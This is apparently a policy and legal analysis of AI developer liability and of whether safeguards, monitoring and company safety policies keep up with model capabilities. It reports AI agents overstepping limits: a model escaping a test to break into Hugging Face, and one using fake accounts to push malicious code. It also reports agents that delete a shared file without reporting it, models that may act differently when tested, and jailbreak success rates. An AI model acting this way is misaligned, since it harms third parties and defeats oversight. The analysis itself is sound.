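The duty to keep up comes from the rules on updates. Normally a manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on the market. Article 11(2) removes this defense when the defect comes from software within the manufacturer's control, or from the lack of an update "necessary to maintain safety". Under Article 4(5), being able to supply updates counts as control. Article 7(3) limits this duty, since a product is not defective solely because a better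 product or update has come out.

Countries may still differ on the development-risk defense. Under Article 18, those that already deny it to manufacturers may continue to do so if they notify the European Commission by December 9, 2026. Others may remove it for particular kinds of product, if the measure is proportionate and serves the public interest. A country that decided the public should not bear the undiscoverable risks of frontier models could therefore try to adopt a rule like the one in *Beshada*.

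All member states must put the directive into national law by the same day, and at least one looks likely to be late. Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* on December 4 that the Austrian government had not yet sent a bill to parliament. An injured Austrian would ordinarily need that law before suing a private company under the new rules.

The directive also leaves out much of what worries people about frontier AI. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property they don't use purely for work, and the loss or corruption of data they don't use for work at all. If an attack disabled a hospital's computers, a patient hurt as a result might have a claim, but the hospital would have none for its own losses. A model that escaped during a test might not count as on the market or in service. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes a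 growing debate about harm during testing and the gaps left when the EU withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in October that lawmakers were split over bringing such rules back.

### January, June and September

Suppose a company releases a model in January 2027 with the best safeguards then available. As in an earlier example, criminals make 1,000 serious attempts a year to misuse it, one in 1,000 succeeds, and each success does $10 million of damage. At the end of June, researchers publish a safeguard that cuts the success rate to one in 10,000. In September a criminal uses the model to injure somebody, and the new safeguard would have prevented the injury.

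The company was not careless in January, when the safeguard did not exist. But if it hosts the model on its own servers, it was still supplying the model in September, when the safeguard could have cut expected harm from $10 million a year to $1 million. Each month of delay therefore added $750,000 in expected harm. If the safeguard would have cost $200,000 a month, including the value of the useful work it blocked, the company would find the delay hard to defend under the Hand calculus. It would be entitled to some time for testing. The English judges in the knitting factory case allowed employers two years to introduce ear protectors, but changing a filter on the company's own servers should take far less time.

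An American court applying product liability law would first have to decide that a hosted model is a product. It would then have to choose the date for judging the state of the art. The company would argue for January, when it released the model. The injured person could argue that a hosted model is supplied to users anew each day, citing *Feldman*, which held a drug manufacturer responsible for what it sold in 1963 based on what it knew that year. The comparison is imperfect because the drug company had learned of a danger, while the AI company has learned of a safeguard. Rule 407 would not exclude the June publication, since it came before the injury. But if the company installed the safeguard in October, jurors in a federal court could not treat the installation as proof of fault.

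In Europe the company would still have control in September, so a court would judge the model by the safety people could expect then. Article 7(3) protects the company if the only complaint is that something better had come out. The company's position is much weaker if the January safeguards had become less effective. Suppose somebody published a trick in May for getting past them, and the success rate rose to one in 100. The model would then have needed an update just to be as safe as it was in January. The criminal's part in the injury would not reduce the company's liability, because Article 13 doesn't allow a reduction on that ground when a defect contributed to the damage.

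In cases between these two, courts will have to decide when people become entitled to expect a better safeguard. That will probably depend on how many other developers have installed it, in which case industry custom matters again.

### Models that nobody can recall

Now suppose that in January the company published the model's weights (the numbers that make it up), and thousands of people downloaded them. In June the company can release a safer version, take down the old one, and ask the businesses that run copies to switch, but it can't change the copies on strangers' computers. Notifying users might have saved a child's teeth, but it doesn't prevent harm when the user is the attacker.

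Nobody yet knows how the European directive's idea of control applies to a model whose weights have been downloaded. The company can still supply an update, and one part of the definition requires nothing more. But it cannot make anyone install the update, so a court might decide that control ended with the download. The court would then judge the model by January's standards however much later the injury happened, up to the usual limit of ten years after release. A company that gave up its power to fix the model would be held to a lower standard than one that kept it. Giving the weights away is unlikely to exempt a company from the law by itself, because the exception for free and open-source software covers only software from outside commercial activity.

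Users can also change a public model. Under Article 8, a business that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it to others becomes a manufacturer. The original developer could argue that its model was safe until somebody removed the safeguards. An injured person could answer that the removal was easy to foresee, and that safeguards anyone can remove were defective from the start.

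Negligence law can correct some of the imbalance if courts examine the decision to publish. In January nobody knew what safeguard would appear in June, but a prudent developer would have known that better ones were likely and that it could not add them to copies already downloaded. In the example, the two models were equally safe on the day of release. Over three years, the hosted model causes $7.5 million of expected harm if the company installs the new safeguard immediately, while the public model causes $30 million if attackers keep using the old copies. This difference is a reason to require stronger safeguards, or a larger safety margin, before an irreversible release.

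The difference would be smaller if attackers lost interest in an aging model. For example, if attempts at misuse halved each year, the totals would be about $6 million and $17.5 million. The difference would be larger if users could also remove the January safeguards, because the public model would then have been more dangerous from the first day.

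## Are workable safeguards improving as fast as capabilities?

Under both the Hand calculus and the state-of-the-art rules, a developer owes more care when a better safeguard appears. People who favor a rising bar often assume that better safeguards will keep appearing as models advance. The evidence supports this assumption fairly well for some kinds of misuse, but much less for the models' own behavior or for theft by foreign governments.

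### How long it takes to get past a safeguard

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had tested more than 30 advanced models by late 2025. Its staff pose as attackers and look for a "universal jailbreak", a method that gets a model to answer a wide range of harmful requests. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two leading models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to defeat the earlier model's protections against biological misuse and more than seven hours to defeat the later model's.

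The UK government described this as a roughly 40-fold improvement between model generations. AISI compared only two models, in one of the best-defended areas, which is not enough to establish a trend. It found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested, and the answers it extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards. Seven hours of expert time at $200 an hour costs $1,400, which would not stop a well-funded group. The delay matters more for novices, who AISI expects would need far longer, and it gives the developer more time to notice an attack and fix the weakness.

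Protection is weaker in areas other than biology. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI researcher Davies (2025) reported that one model took about five hours to break on biological requests and about 10 minutes on other harmful ones. Biology may be easier to defend because fewer harmless requests resemble dangerous ones. Models with public weights were about 15 times easier to break than closed models.

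AISI also checked whether more capable models resist attacks better, comparing their scores on a hard science test with their resistance in a public attack competition. The R² was 0.097, so differences in capability accounted for only about a tenth of the differences in resistance. Davies concluded that improvement was "driven by effort and investment, not model capability". More capable models therefore don't automatically have better safeguards, and a company that says a safeguard isn't feasible may simply not have funded the work.

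More recent figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the security company Gray Swan. It measures the chance that a single attempt to get past a model's safeguards will succeed. For requests about biological weapons, the chance was 2.9 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. For chemical weapons, the figures were 1.4 and 5.7 percent. But an attacker can try repeatedly. If the attempts were independent, a 2.9 percent chance per attempt would mean a chance of 1 − 0.971¹⁰⁰, or about 95 percent, of at least one success in 100. Real attempts are not independent, and a developer that watches for repeated attacks could ban the attacker long before the hundredth. These percentages can't be converted into AISI's hours, so they don't show whether the improvement of 2025 has continued.

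Capabilities have meanwhile improved quickly. The models in AISI's 2025 report rarely got past the early stages of a simulated attack on a computer network. A year later, according to UK AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), both OpenAI models solved the institute's hardest simulation, a company network with no deliberately planted way in. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result shows what those safeguards now have to prevent.

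### What a filter costs

The best-documented reduction in a safeguard's burden is for Anthropic's classifiers, which are separate AI systems that screen a model's conversations for dangerous content. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) reported in *Constitutional Classifiers* that an early version increased computing costs by 23.7 percent and refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reduced the refusal rate to 0.05 percent, and Anthropic put the extra computing at about 1 percent. Under the Hand calculus, a lower burden reduces the residual risk that a developer can reasonably leave in place.

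Computing is only part of the cost. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, listing the company's biological safeguards among decisions that were "very costly to us commercially". Amodei gave no figures. Most of the cost may come from lost customers, because a refusal rate that averages 0.05 percent can be much higher among biologists, whose ordinary questions are more likely to look dangerous.

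A safeguard also works only if the company switches it on. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes an 11-month gap in filtering that Anthropic disclosed in August. Contractors are a much smaller group than the public, but Anthropic still downgraded its earlier verdict on the risk. In this case the technology existed and was affordable, and better auditing would have helped more than better classifiers.

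### Removing dangerous knowledge

Filters on a company's servers can't prevent misuse of a model that people download and run themselves. Developers could instead leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. AISI saw early evidence that this could work, but was unsure how precisely developers could remove a harmful ability without damaging useful ones.

The Chinese developer Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it published in November 2026. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, still above its predecessor's 33 percent.

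This safeguard made Moonshot's model less capable, and some of the loss presumably falls on people who use the model to defend their own systems. The missing knowledge is hard to restore by switching something off, as users might with a filter, though they could try to retrain the model. But the new model still gained 48 points over its predecessor, compared with the 57.5 it would have gained without the safeguard, so Moonshot released a much more capable hacking tool than before. This would count as progress under a rule based only on whether safeguards had improved, but might not under one based on residual risk.

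### Do the models themselves behave better?

Filters mainly stop people from misusing a model. They are less useful when the model does something harmful that nobody asked for. To prevent that, developers train models to behave as intended (alignment) and monitor what the models do.

Gray Swan's tracker includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The company writes the tests and keeps them private so that developers cannot train on them. Each model faces 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and Gray Swan runs each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a large file that another team was using and finished without reporting it. These are some of the results for the 20 models tested.

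| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The highest cheating rate is almost 80 times the lowest, and the model with the lowest rate is also one of the most capable. A developer whose model cheats often could therefore hardly argue that capable models cannot be made to cheat less. It might still need time to learn how, since OpenAI and Anthropic do not have to share their training methods.

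Progress has not been steady, even at OpenAI. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reported in September that the model attempted unauthorized attacks more often than two of its predecessors. The attacks were all simulated, and the model's cyber filters were switched off. Two months later, GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate on Gray Swan's test, but the two tests measure different behavior, so this result does not show that OpenAI had fixed the earlier problem.

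In a more serious case, AISI asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network, and left the model's internet connection on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unauthorized actions affecting real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), it used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was because of improved training or because the models recognized that they were being tested.

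Evidence on whether safety training generalizes is mixed. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. The models' own misbehavior on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero, even though giving advice is quite different from acting well. Training on cases that closely resembled the test also improved test scores, but not results on separate audits. A developer could therefore clear a safety bar by training on cases like those in the test, without making its model safer anywhere else. Jack Lindsey, of Anthropic's interpretability team, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly".

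Monitoring could catch what training misses, but it may be getting harder. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving model are weakening. Searches of old records can also miss incidents. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company first searched about 141,000 records of tests in which a model might have reached the internet and found three cases of unauthorized access to outside systems, but it missed a set of records that contained a fourth. Anthropic then scanned 481 million records and found no others as serious, which suggests that such incidents were rare in its own testing.

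### Low risk because the models could do little

METR's review of Anthropic's safety claims gives the clearest outside view of how much safeguards contribute. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic rated the risk of a catastrophe caused by misaligned models, meaning models with aims their developer did not intend, as "low". The previous rating was "very low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by a security blogger.

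Anthropic started from the claim that its models were unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", roughly the ability to do harmful things unnoticed. It then argued that the misalignment it knew about would do little harm, that severe and widespread hidden misalignment was very unlikely, and that its precautions would probably limit the damage if some of these claims were wrong. It acknowledged that the models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believed, and that relevant abilities could change suddenly as models grew.

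In METR's October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave as their best guess that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

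Jurkovic and colleagues called their review relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could veto or redact what they wrote. It redacted nothing, and they did not change any conclusions.

If a model's risk is low mainly because it lacks dangerous capabilities, the risk can rise sharply when a successor gains them. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that there is a 1 in 100 chance that a model is capable of causing a catastrophe, a 1 in 5 chance that a capable model would try, and a 1 in 2 chance that monitoring would fail to stop it. The combined risk is 1 in 1,000. If a successor is certainly capable and nothing else changes, the risk becomes 1 in 10, and alignment and monitoring together would have to cut it by a factor of 100 to return it to 1 in 1,000. A developer would therefore need good evidence about whether the model would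 try and whether monitoring would stop it before the capability arrives, and METR found that evidence lacking.

Showing that capabilities are limited is also becoming harder. In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do. Partly because of other evidence, METR still thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. By November, it was less reassured about AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

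### Protecting the weights from a government

A thief who copies a model's weights can run the model without the company's filters or monitoring. The RAND report *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) describes five levels of protection. The fifth is meant to stop most top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers. RAND judged that this level was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic cited that judgment when it revised its safety policy in February 2026.

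RAND's measures for the highest level include completely isolated networks for training and research, and special hardware that would keep the weights secure while the model answers questions. They also include a physical limit on how fast data can leave the system. Copying one terabyte of weights over a connection that carries 10 kilobytes a second would take more than three years. But a service with hundreds of millions of users has to send out data far faster, so the developer would need a way to let answers out while keeping the weights in.

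The many lesser protections available, such as restricting which employees can reach the weights, can stop ordinary criminals and make theft harder for a government. An AI developer that has adopted all of them may have taken reasonable care, but it still cannot honestly promise to stop a determined state from stealing the weights. States also have a stronger motive to steal more capable models.

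### When no feasible safeguard is enough

Suppose the acceptable limit is $10 million of expected harm a year, and a new model would cause an expected $60 million even with every safeguard that works. The developer could release the model under a rule that requires only the best available safeguards, but not under one that limits the risk remaining after safeguards are applied. The two rules may lead to the same decisions for years while safeguards keep up with capabilities, and then to different decisions about the most dangerous model so far.

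The developer has options between full release and abandoning the model. It could remove particular abilities, as Moonshot tried to do, or give access only to customers whose identity and purpose it has checked. If those customers account for a tenth of the attempted misuse, expected harm might fall to $6 million, within the limit. The developer could also wait for better safeguards. Amodei listed delaying Mythos among Anthropic's costly decisions, and Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved a model after it failed to meet the company's standards in alignment tests.

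Withholding a model from the public works best against misuse by customers. It does not stop a government from stealing the weights, or prevent the model from causing harm when the company's own staff use it. In its *Risk Report*, Anthropic judged that catastrophic harm from misaligned models was more likely to come from use within the company than from outside use. A safety bar that applies only at release comes too late for those dangers, so the developer would have to limit its own use of the model, delete it, or not train it.

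A decision not to train a model is especially hard to justify with evidence, because nobody can test the model before it exists. Developers can forecast a model's abilities from earlier models, and METR found Mythos 5's abilities consistent with the existing trend. But they would also have to forecast which safeguards would be ready by the time training finished. If they expected a workable safeguard and it was not ready, they would have a model that they could not protect from a state.

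## Have AI companies' own safety policies risen with their models?

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, released in September 2023, listed levels of capability and the safeguards that each level required. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if a model was about to reach the next level before the safeguards were ready. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the nonprofit Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Williams and Freund count eleven other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in February 2026.

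Over those years Anthropic strengthened the safeguards it uses but weakened its promises about future ones. OpenAI, by contrast, held back work on new models in 2026 and shelved one of them, although its framework lets it loosen safeguards if a rival is careless.

### From a trigger to a checkpoint

Anthropic's 2023 policy was close to an automatic bar. One of its triggers was "autonomous replication and adaptation", roughly a model's ability to copy itself to other computers and keep running without human help. A model with this ability needed a stronger set of safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). In October 2024 Anthropic turned the trigger into a "checkpoint". When a model reaches it, the company must test the model more and speed up work on stronger safeguards, but does not have to apply them.

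The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says that the company chose the original threshold while it was still working out what the threats were. It later concluded that these abilities, at the level it had first considered, did not require ASL-3. This is a drawback of fixing triggers in advance, because the people who write them know less than the people who later apply them. But Anthropic was the only judge of whether its own trigger was too strict.

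The same revision, in 2024, required Anthropic to make the case that a model is far enough below a threshold. Under the first policy, a model crossed a threshold if it did well enough on tests chosen beforehand. The new requirement is stricter when the evidence is unclear. In May 2025, the company released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards while still determining whether the model needed them.

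Other changes made the policy easier to meet. Anthropic doubled the time allowed between full rounds of testing from three months to six, because the shorter interval had left its teams too little time to improve the tests. It also dropped a fixed sixfold margin between its current models and a threshold, saying the science of testing could not support so precise a number. In March 2025 it withdrew a promise to have tests for the next safety level ready by the time its models reached the current one.

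On May 14, 2025, eight days before it activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the standard's security requirements. The earlier text had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state from the threats it covered, while the new text excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model, and that the main danger was large numbers of users getting around its filters. That may well be right, but relaxing a requirement so soon before having to meet it invites suspicion.

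### Why Anthropic dropped the pause

Version 3.0 was a complete rewrite. The table compares it with the earlier versions in two situations that matter most for a rising bar.

| Version | If Anthropic's own safeguards are not ready | If a rival's safeguards are weaker |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Pause | Loosen safeguards only in an extreme emergency, after consulting governments |
| October 2024 to February 2026 | Pause | May lower its own safeguards, while pressing the US government to act |
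| Since February 2026 | No general promise to pause | Does not promise to follow its strictest recommendations alone |

Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem. According to Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the danger to society depends on what developers do collectively. If one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had "not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

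Whether a pause would reduce harm depends partly on how many attackers would switch to another company's model. Suppose misuse of Anthropic's model causes $10 million of expected harm a year, and an equally capable rival model has weaker safeguards that let three times as many attempts succeed. If Anthropic withdraws its model and every attacker switches to the rival, the expected harm rises to $30 million. If only a quarter of them switch, it falls to $7.5 million. In this example, a pause reduces harm if fewer than a third of the attackers switch.

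The argument is weaker for dangers that do not come from customers. If Anthropic doesn't train a model, nobody can steal it and it cannot sabotage the company's own research, whatever rivals do. To justify continuing despite those dangers, Anthropic has to rely on the second half of its argument, the much harder-to-check claim that staying at the frontier lets it do safety research and influence others.

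Anthropic also found its old rules too rigid. It used to list specific controls for future safety levels, and now asks what argument a developer would need to make about the risk. This allows for safeguards not yet invented. It also makes violations harder to spot, because outsiders can see whether a company has installed a particular control but may disagree about whether an argument is "strong". Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

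Williams and Freund at first disliked the rewrite but came to favor it on balance. They stress that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place. They also doubt that Anthropic would ever have paused, and the escape clause about rivals had already made the old promise conditional. Retaining the promise and relying on that clause would have given Anthropic a reason to understate its own contribution to the risk. They would rather a company admit its limits than leave in place a promise it would break.

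They still make substantial criticisms. They argue that a real pause would have been a credible warning that might have moved governments to act, while a report in which a company calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies going ahead will not get the same reaction. Other companies that copied Anthropic's policy may copy the retreat without adopting the new reporting that came with it. And if only regulation can solve the collective action problem, they think Anthropic should be campaigning harder for it. They suggest promises Anthropic could have made alone without giving up much, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before releasing its most capable models.

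Anthropic's new reporting consists mainly of Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public goals. The reports cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally, and in them the company has to explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. This standard differs from keeping risk below an acceptable level because a more useful model may now carry more residual risk, as under the Hand calculus. The roadmap's stated purpose includes "raising the bar over time", but its goals are not binding.

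### The cost of admitting that a model is dangerous

Anthropic had another reason for the rewrite, which applies to any company that enforces its own thresholds. Under the old policy, Anthropic decided whether its model had crossed a threshold, and declaring one of the higher thresholds crossed could have committed it to a very expensive security program or a pause. Williams and Freund report the company's view that this encouraged it not to declare a threshold crossed, which could mislead everyone else about the danger.

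The release of Claude Opus 4 is evidence against the strongest version of this worry, because Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards before it was sure the model required them. But the safeguards were ready by then, so Anthropic could be cautious and still release the model. The temptation to avoid safeguards grows as they become more burdensome, so it is likely to be greatest for the most dangerous models.

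Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy commits the company to less when it admits that a model is dangerous. Previously, the policy indicated that a model able to help a well-equipped team create new biological weapons, for example, would need security that could stop theft by states. Anthropic now promises to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use, and leaves the tougher security as a recommendation for the whole industry. This change should make its reports more honest, but if the danger is real, honest reporting is a poor substitute for the tougher security.

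Some temptation remains, because Anthropic can still rewrite the thresholds. The most important one covers models that automate AI research. Under the February 2026 version, a model would cross it by compressing two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one. After revisions in April and July, the threshold is met if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed for reasons that probably involve automation. Doubling means two years' progress in one, so if a normal year brings a ninefold gain in computing power and efficiency combined, a doubled year brings an 81-fold gain.

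In July Anthropic clarified that the second test does not apply if AI tools greatly speed up its research but other factors keep overall progress level. It reasons that such a trend is more likely to continue than to accelerate, and the threshold is meant to catch AI systems that rapidly improve their successors. That purpose is sensible, but a company could depend heavily on AI for its research and remain below the threshold.

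Anthropic revised its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons in May. A model used to cross it by giving significant help to a moderately funded team with expert support. Now the model has to stand in for one of the few hundred or so specialists whom such a project would otherwise need to recruit, which is harder. But the weapon no longer has to be far worse than COVID-19, only comparable to it or worse. Anthropic said the revision better matches the threat it is concerned about. Because one change makes the threshold harder to reach and the other makes it easier, it is hard to say whether the bar rose or fell.

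### When a rival is safer

Appendix A of Anthropic's policy contains three commitments that depend on competitors. Two can require the company to delay, but only once it has a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold for automating AI research.

Anthropic must delay if it has a highly capable model, or will have one imminently, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. The delay lasts until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic must also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that kind of argument. It must then match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk.

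Neither commitment covers a close race against a careless competitor, which is the race the collective action argument describes. The first would not apply because Anthropic would have no lead, and one careless company is enough to rule out the second. In April Anthropic added that it may pause in other circumstances too. It says it would "strongly consider" doing so, but it does not have to.

The third commitment, "general upleveling", applies to any model. Anthropic must have strong evidence that a competitor has adopted a safeguard meeting two conditions:

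- It is a significant improvement on Anthropic's own equivalent at reducing the risks the policy prioritizes.
- Anthropic could adopt it for about the same effort or cost as the competitor, or less.

Anthropic will then make "a significant effort" to match or beat that standard, but will not necessarily delay development or release meanwhile. It could therefore release a model without the better safeguard and still keep its commitment, if it was working seriously on the problem.

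The commitment can only raise Anthropic's standard, since a rival's weaker safeguards do not release Anthropic from anything. That makes it the closest thing in the policy to a safety bar that rises with the state of the art. It is more demanding than following industry custom, because a single competitor can set the standard, but less demanding than the Hand calculus. Suppose a safeguard cost a rival $5 million, would cost Anthropic $15 million, and would prevent $100 million of expected harm. The Hand calculus would require it, but the upleveling commitment would not, because Anthropic would have to pay three times as much as its rival.

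The evidence may also be hard to get. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated less than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on Gray Swan's test, so OpenAI may be doing something better. But Anthropic would need to know what that is and how much it would cost to copy. It could also argue that cheating on ordinary tasks is weak evidence about catastrophic risk. The commitment should work best for safeguards whose details and costs developers publish.

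### When a rival is more dangerous

Other companies' policies also refer to rivals, but mostly to allow weaker safeguards. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), another GovAI study, covered 13 organizations with published frameworks that October. At least six appeared to consider a model's marginal risk compared with competitors' models.

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its safety policy that allows it to lower its own requirements in an area if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has a model with High or Critical capability there and lacks comparable safeguards. OpenAI must judge that lowering them does not "meaningfully increase" the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, stay more protective than the other developer, and share information to prove it.

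These restrictions are real, but the requirement to stay more protective than a careless rival is easy to meet. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99 percent of attacks and the rival's stop half. If OpenAI weakened its safeguards so that they stopped only 60 percent, it would still be more protective than the rival, but 40 times as many attacks would get through as before. Only the judgment about overall risk could prevent that change.

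In February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September but kept a narrower version, under which it may adjust its recommended security if a model has no meaningful advantage over public models with weaker security, or if the benefits of releasing the weights outweigh the risks. It revised the framework again in April 2026, starting from the September text.

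Under Meta's 2025 framework, a model reached the "critical" threshold only if a catastrophe would not occur without "this particular model". If two companies each had a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, the definition, read literally, would cover neither, because neither would be essential. Williams and colleagues find it unclear how Meta applies the definition in practice.

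Comparing a model with its rivals is sometimes reasonable. If anyone can already download an equally dangerous model, withholding one more may achieve little. But a company that relies on this argument has to know what the other model can do, how good its safeguards are, and how attackers will respond. Developers struggle to measure even their own models, and rivals keep some of their safeguards secret. Attackers may not know that a rival's more dangerous model exists, or may find it hard to run. They may also get further with two models than with either alone. Williams and colleagues point out that no aviation company could persuade a regulator to relax its safety rules because a competitor had killed more passengers.

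The company's argument amounts to a claim that the harm would have happened anyway, which may not work in court. Williams and colleagues compare the situation to that of a worker who breathes asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two would have been enough to cause the disease. Each mine's operator could claim that its carelessness made no difference, but some courts would hold all of the operators liable. A developer that had safeguards and then removed them would also struggle to argue that the danger was unforeseeable.

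### How small increases add up

Total risk could grow even if every company measured marginal risk perfectly. Suppose six companies each relax their safeguards twice a year, and each change raises the total risk by 5 percent, which everyone considers too small to matter. After one year, the total risk is about 80 percent higher (1.05¹² ≈ 1.8). Williams and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" effect. They also describe a faster version, in which one company drops its safeguards and the others quickly follow.

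The growth comes from measuring each change against the risk left by previous changes. If the companies together could add no more than 5 percent to the risk level of, say, January 2025, the first change would use up the whole allowance. However, a fixed baseline leaves out dangerous models that have since become public and that nobody can withdraw.

Comparing models makes even less sense for loss of control, because the risks add up. If each of two models has an independent 1 percent chance of escaping control, the chance that at least one does is about 2 percent. With six such models, it is almost 6 percent, so the sixth company cannot justify its own 1 percent risk by pointing to the other five.

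Anthropic's current policy deals with part of this problem. If the company decides to go ahead largely because its rivals are also dangerous, both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees, must approve the Risk Report. The company must also publish its comparison with competitors and acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the marginal risk is small. Readers could then at least see a gradual increase in risk across successive reports.

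### What OpenAI did in 2026

In August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out hacking ability at its framework's Critical level in Astra, an unreleased model. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) classifies a model as Critical if, among other things, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. The company paused all internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. On September 1, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model at the Critical level.

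The capability threshold worked here roughly as its supporters would hope. OpenAI acted while it was still unsure, and applied safeguards during development instead of waiting for release. Anthropic's policy has no threshold for hacking, so the same discovery at Anthropic would not by itself have required any action under that policy.

The threshold had not helped a few weeks earlier, when a different OpenAI model escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was not monitoring that model because it had underestimated what the model could do. A rule that adds safeguards as capability grows depends on measuring that capability correctly.

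OpenAI went further after that incident. It paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the models it planned to release, and put its largest planned training run on hold until it had more evidence that its models would behave as intended. It also required monitoring of all text that its more capable models produce during training and tests that involve tools. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the work being monitored. Unmonitored work adds nothing to this figure, so some news reports were wrong to describe it as a fifth of OpenAI's total computing power.

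On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been due the following month, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, its head of safety, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two tests of whether it stayed within what users had authorized and whether it reported its actions accurately (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*).

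This is better evidence of a working safety bar than any policy document, because the company gave up a planned product. It also supports using judgment over fixed triggers, since these tests measured how the model behaved, while OpenAI's capability thresholds measure what a model can do. But outsiders don't know how much worse the model was, or how much worse it could have been and still been released.

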